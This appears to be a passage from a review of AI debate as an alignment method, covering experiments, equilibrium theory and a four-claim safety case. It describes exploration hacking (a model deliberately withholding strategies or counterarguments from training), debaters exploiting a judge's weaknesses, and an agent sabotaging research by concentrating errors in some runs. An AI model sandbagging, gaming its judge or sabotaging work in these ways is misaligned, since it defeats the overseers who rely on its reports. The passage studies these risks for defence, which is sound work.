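Speeches after the opening statements seem to have little effect on the judge's verdict. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time in the three pairs where debate helped. They didn't test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

Kenton and colleagues let the claimant answer the critique. This gave no advantage with the ordinary judge. With the weaker judge, three turns worked better than two, and two better than one. The claimant's answer nearly made up for the judge's weakness, even though the claimant used it to accuse the critic in bold type and capital letters.

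Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by sampling. For each of 28 questions in coding, logic and formal proof, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers then favoured the texts that got the best results from the judge for the side that wrote them. Adding a critique generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Adding a reply helped further in coding and logic, but reduced accuracy in formal proof. To test whether the gains came simply from producing more text, the researchers gave the claimant an equal amount of extra reasoning instead. Debate still did better than this in coding and logic, but not in formal proof.

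Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy, although the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small effect. In theory, a liar loses because the opponent finds the best reply, but in these tests an ordinary critique provided most of the benefit, perhaps because the questions were too easy to need a better one.

Another problem is that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Because earlier work had found this bias, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had both debaters speak at once in each round. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge gains from turn-taking only by using a verdict rule designed for it, and a bias towards the second speaker does not replace such a rule.

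None of these experiments isolates the effect of disclosing evidence in steps. An extra round lets debaters see what the other side has said, but it also adds arguments and another chance to sway the judge. A clean test would keep the available documents, the number each side can show and the length of the speeches the same, and change only whether one debater sees the other's document before choosing its own. Each version would also need its own verdict rule. With such rules, taking turns would cut the error rate from about 16% to 9% in Glazer and Rubinstein's example with five reports.

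### Why an equilibrium is not yet a trained model

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to any other strategy, but training tries only a few strategies. It samples debates, reinforces whatever earned the most reward, and repeats. It may settle where no small change helps, even though a very different strategy would do much better.

Suppose an honest answer would win 90% of debates and the model's usual evasive answer wins 60%. If the model gives the honest answer once in a million attempts, that answer has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 training debates, and training can't reward it unless it appears.

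Even debaters that reached an equilibrium might not behave as the theory predicts, because their best strategy depends on the actual judge. If that judge is impressed by length, the best strategy includes long critiques. The theorems rule out bad equilibria only if the judge's errors stay within the assumed limits.

It is also hard to tell whether training has reached an equilibrium, because a steady win rate may only mean that both sides are improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched claimants with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. At first, later versions did better against the same opponent. After about 40% of the training, neither side was clearly improving, and the two didn't seem to be cycling through strategies. This is encouraging, but it shows only that each side held up against versions of its opponent that training had produced.

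Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on questions about long texts, using the prover-estimator protocol, which theorists designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. To imitate the theorem's leader and follower, they updated the estimator in every training round and the prover in every fifth. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it.

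The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The model was tiny by current standards, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment also changed the game by training the estimator to give accurate probabilities, whereas in the original protocol the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Still, the experiment does show that a proof about equilibria doesn't ensure that a particular training run will find one.

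### A safety case with four claims

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* imagines an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work with false results. The company trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, not just a point where small changes no longer help.
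2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the company keeps debating the agent's work and retraining it.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The main threat to the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a model might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The company therefore needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. The sketch suggests freezing the claimant and training the critic further. If the claimant's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. As of 2025, the sketch left open how to get a robust guarantee.

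Kenton and colleagues have since run a related but easier test. They told claimants to give wrong answers, but training overcame the instruction, and peak accuracy was about as high as without it. However, the model had no stake in preserving the behaviour and didn't try to hide better answers from training. The researchers call the test relatively mild and leave testing learned misbehaviour for future work.

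The second claim depends on the human judges. Random errors should average out over many debates, but a shared bias rewards the same wrong answers every time. Training also needs far more verdicts than people can give, so the sketch uses a model that imitates human judges, and this model may add its own biases. The company could measure these errors on questions with known answers, but people may make different errors on questions whose answers are unknown.

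Using several judges may help somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of people using weighted votes improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, a gain of 19.5 points, compared with 16.3 for single judges. None of the panel methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority that started out right gave way more often than a minority that started out wrong. This is a problem for a plan that uses AI judges in place of people.

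For the third claim, accuracy needs to last as training continues. Kenton and colleagues' results support this for mathematics, where accuracy stayed steady through many further training steps with debate but not with the judge alone. Research questions are harder to judge, though, and new tasks may also change how the agent behaves.

The fourth claim restricts the argument to settings that tolerate some errors. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre and uses the paper only if it survives repeated debates. If a single mistake could be disastrous, retraining would come too late, and the third and fourth claims would both fail.

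Even in a setting that tolerates some errors, a low average error rate may not be enough. Suppose each run involves 200 actions, the agent errs in 1% of them, and effective sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 25,000. But an agent that made no errors in four runs out of five and took ten bad actions in the fifth would have the same average error rate. Unless a debate caught it in time, it could sabotage a fifth of its runs. The company therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, but the prover-estimator theorem's guarantee holds only on average over many questions.
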